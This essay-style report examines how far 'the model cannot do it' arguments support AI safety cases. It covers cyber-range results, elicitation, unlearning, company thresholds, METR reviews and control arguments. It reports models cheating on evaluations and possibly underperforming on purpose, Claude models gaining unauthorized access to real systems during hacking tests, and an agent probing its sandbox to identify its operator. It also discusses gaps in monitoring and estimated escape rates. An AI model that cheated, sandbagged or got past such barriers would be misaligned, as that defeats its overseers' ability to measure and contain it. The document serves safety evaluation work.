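The list of required abilities can also be incomplete. A model that can't find a flaw in the hospital's software may still write a convincing email that gets an employee's password.

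### What repeated failures can prove

Even a perfect choice of tests leaves a statistical problem. If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of failing all n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system fails all 30 trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 9.5%, or roughly 3/n for n trials, so the test can't rule out a success rate of one in 11. A system with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 30 trials 74% of the time.

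| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |

A 1% success rate can be dangerous if it is easy to try again after a failure. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. This matters a lot for an attacker who searches a private copy of software for flaws, since nobody notices the failures. It matters less for an attack on a live network, where an early mistake may alert the defenders.

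The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but repeated runs of one task rarely are. METR found that they mostly either all succeed or all fail. Suppose the 30 trials are six runs on each of five tasks. In the extreme case where the task alone determines the result, the 30 runs contain only five independent results, and the upper bound on the share of such tasks the system can do is 45%. Adding new tasks lowers this bound much faster than rerunning the old ones.

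### The UK network test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished but averaged 16 steps. Counting steps gave a much better warning of what Opus 4.6 could do, because on a pass-or-fail measure it would have scored the same as a model that completed none.

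AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

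| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 independent runs put the 95% lower bound on the success rate at 78%, so chance can't explain the difference from a model that never succeeded. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

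The broader claim that the latest models can't compromise a hardened network by themselves no longer holds, though the new results don't make GPT-5.6 Sol any more capable. A safety case should therefore name the model it covers, and a regulator shouldn't apply it to that model's successor.

Even for Sol, failing on Zero Energy was weak evidence of inability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested both models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

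| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol solved about one in six of the Hard challenges, so it had some of the skill that Zero Energy requires. GPT-6 Astra took over a hardened network in every completed run, but a tester who used only the Elite challenges would have found no measurable ability. Irregular's difficulty levels may also fit AI systems poorly, since Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones.

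AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, on a network with no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The test therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-defended company. But a developer who wanted to make an inability argument for the model would now have to show, for example, that active defenders would stop it, and AISI's test provides no evidence of that.

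The rate of progress determines how long an inability claim is likely to last. If a harmful task requires a time horizon T and the best model has a horizon h, the remaining time is

D × log₂(T / h)

where D is the doubling time. If T is 16 hours and h is four, two doublings remain. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks, which would leave 16 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, which would leave only nine. Later models then beat that trend.

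The problem extends to people no company supervises, because anyone can download open models. In July, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI warns that this lag doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the most recent jumps in performance.

### Under-elicitation

The elicitation premise is hard to establish because testers have to rule out methods they haven't thought of. Token limits are the simplest example. McFadyen and colleagues found that a system can show abilities under a higher limit that it doesn't show under a lower one. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months came from tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, while some runs on The Last Ones used up to 100 million.

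The budget should match what a likely attacker could spend. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168, which an ordinary criminal could easily afford, and a government could spend thousands of times more. A developer could reasonably claim that a model cannot do something on a budget of $1,000, but the claim should include that figure.

A badly connected scaffold can also make a system score below its ability. Testers can estimate how much they missed by giving a second team more time and asking it to beat the first team's score. If the second team scores much higher, the first team's work was inadequate. Both teams may still have missed the same technique if their scores are close, so a developer should leave a margin between the best result and the level that would be dangerous.

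Cheating makes failures harder to interpret. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Counting a cheating run as a success overstates what the model can do, but counting it as a failure may understate it, because the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. A model might also do badly on purpose, in which case a low score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

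### Removed skills and filtered data

A developer can try to remove an ability through unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether the knowledge was gone. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then asked about others that couldn't be guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Since the fine-tuning hadn't taught those answers, most of the information must still have been in the models.

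Filtering the training data is more promising, because a model can't retain what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did badly on questions about the removed subject and about as well as ordinary models on everything else. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training could resist.

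That is good evidence of durability, but only against attacks no stronger than the one tested. By the approximation in the European Commission's guidelines, fine-tuning a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/8,000 of the threshold for a general-purpose model. Many organizations could afford far more computation, but collecting that much specialized text would probably be harder for them than paying for the computers.

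O'Brien and colleagues found a more basic weakness in filtering, which is that their filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt or came from a search tool. A filtered model therefore lacks specific knowledge more than the ability to understand it. If the product includes web search, the developer has to test the model with search turned on.

Later work on biological models is less encouraging about whether filtering lasts. In October 2026, AISI assessed filtering in open-weight protein models and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Black and colleagues (2025) had found something similar with Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. Fine-tuning on 110 human viruses improved the model's predictions for viruses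 it had not been trained on, but the recovery was limited. On one test of recognizing important mutations, the fine-tuned model scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

These results don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the models and attacks were different. The results may differ because a biological model learns general patterns from permitted sequences and needs little extra data to extend them to excluded ones, while facts in a text are often harder to predict from other facts. In either case, removing data doesn't by itself show that a system lacks an ability. That claim still needs tests after fine-tuning, with the amount of data and computation stated.

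Whether a removed skill stays removed matters most for models that people can download. A company that controls who can fine-tune its model may be able to keep a restorable skill hidden, but it is then relying on restricted access as well as the model's inability.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies use claims about what a model cannot do to decide when stricter safeguards apply. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, and a model below a threshold needs less protection. The table compares OpenAI's current threshold for the highest level of cyber risk with the thresholds for AI research in three 2025 frameworks: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

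| Company and threshold | What the model must be able to do | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical cyber capability | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a broad goal | Task skill and unaided ability |
| OpenAI, High self-improvement (2025) | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Usefulness to people |
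| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement (2025) | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Unaided ability, or the speed of research |
| Anthropic, AI research (2025) | Fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Unaided ability across a job |
| Google DeepMind, AI research (2025) | Fully automate any Google team that works on AI algorithms, at similar cost | Unaided ability across a team's work |

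Thresholds that require full automation can miss large effects. Suppose AI does 95% of a research project almost instantly, and people do the remaining 5% at their usual speed. The project takes about a twentieth of the time, although the AI can't fully automate anyone's job. The real gain would probably be smaller, because experiments take time to run. Still, a company could truthfully report that its model was below such a threshold while its research was moving much faster.

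Thresholds based on speed avoid this problem but are harder to test before release. Outsiders can't run a benchmark for "a fifth of the time it took in 2024". The company has to estimate, mostly from internal evidence, how fast its research would have gone without the model.

A framework also needs a rule for inconclusive tests. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks, so it scaled up its testing of safeguards and security to suit a model with those abilities. It is right to assume a dangerous ability until tests rule it out, because firm evidence of it may come only after someone has used it.

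### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 makes eight claims about the risk from misaligned models, which are models with tendencies their developers didn't intend. Only one is directly about lacking an ability: the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skills needed to do harm without anyone noticing. The others mostly concern how likely misalignment is and how well Anthropic could limit the damage.

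Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

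One can consistently accept Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting much of its argument. An engineer can think a bridge is safe because only bicycles use it, even while finding the builder's calculations poor, but that reason no longer applies once trucks use the bridge. Similarly, METR's judgment about the July models doesn't carry over to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic lists sudden changes in ability as models grow among the limitations of its case.

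The review was also light, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it required no redactions. A year earlier, METR had also relied partly on limited capabilities in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR replied in May that the report didn't adequately support this. According to METR's updated review, Opus 4.6 and other recent models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The employees knew the model well, but they used similar tools and were judging their employer's product, so their answers were much less informative than 16 independent tests would have been.

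In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to set a quick upper bound on the model's ability, but the model did too well for METR to set one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR had seen the model misread subtle instructions, choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. The results also fitted the earlier trend, and Anthropic supplied a little supporting evidence.

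This judgment may well have been right, but it relied on a forecast from the trend and a list of observed weaknesses, either of which the next model might invalidate. The original kind of inability argument relied on the premise that the model fails the tests, and that premise no longer held.

By November, METR had much more access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible because models should reach an early warning threshold well before the catastrophic risk becomes high.

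Outsiders can't fully check this judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

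### Evidence that limits on permission work

Once developers can no longer show that a system lacks a dangerous ability, they have to rely more on preventing the system from using it. They then need what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, which a low benchmark score does little to support. Developers have to show that the barriers cover every route to the harmful action, that they work under attack, and that someone would notice if they failed.

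Telling an AI system that it has no access to something does not block that access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anyone relying on the written description of the test would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't reach a real target.

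The search for these incidents also had gaps. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth case from January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, which turned up no further cases of similar severity. The wider search is much stronger evidence, but finding no other incidents is informative only to the extent that the search would have detected them. Developers can measure this by planting fake incidents in the logs and counting how many the search detects.

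Barriers need to be tested by people trying to break them. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to reveal little about the outside. Without escaping, and despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

A permission-based claim also depends on a narrower inability claim, that the system can't get past the barrier. This becomes harder to show as models get better at attacking networks, since a sandbox is itself a secured computer system. The statistical limits also apply here. If a system fails to escape in 10,000 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on its escape rate is about 0.03%. At that rate, a million attempts in actual use would produce about 300 escapes.
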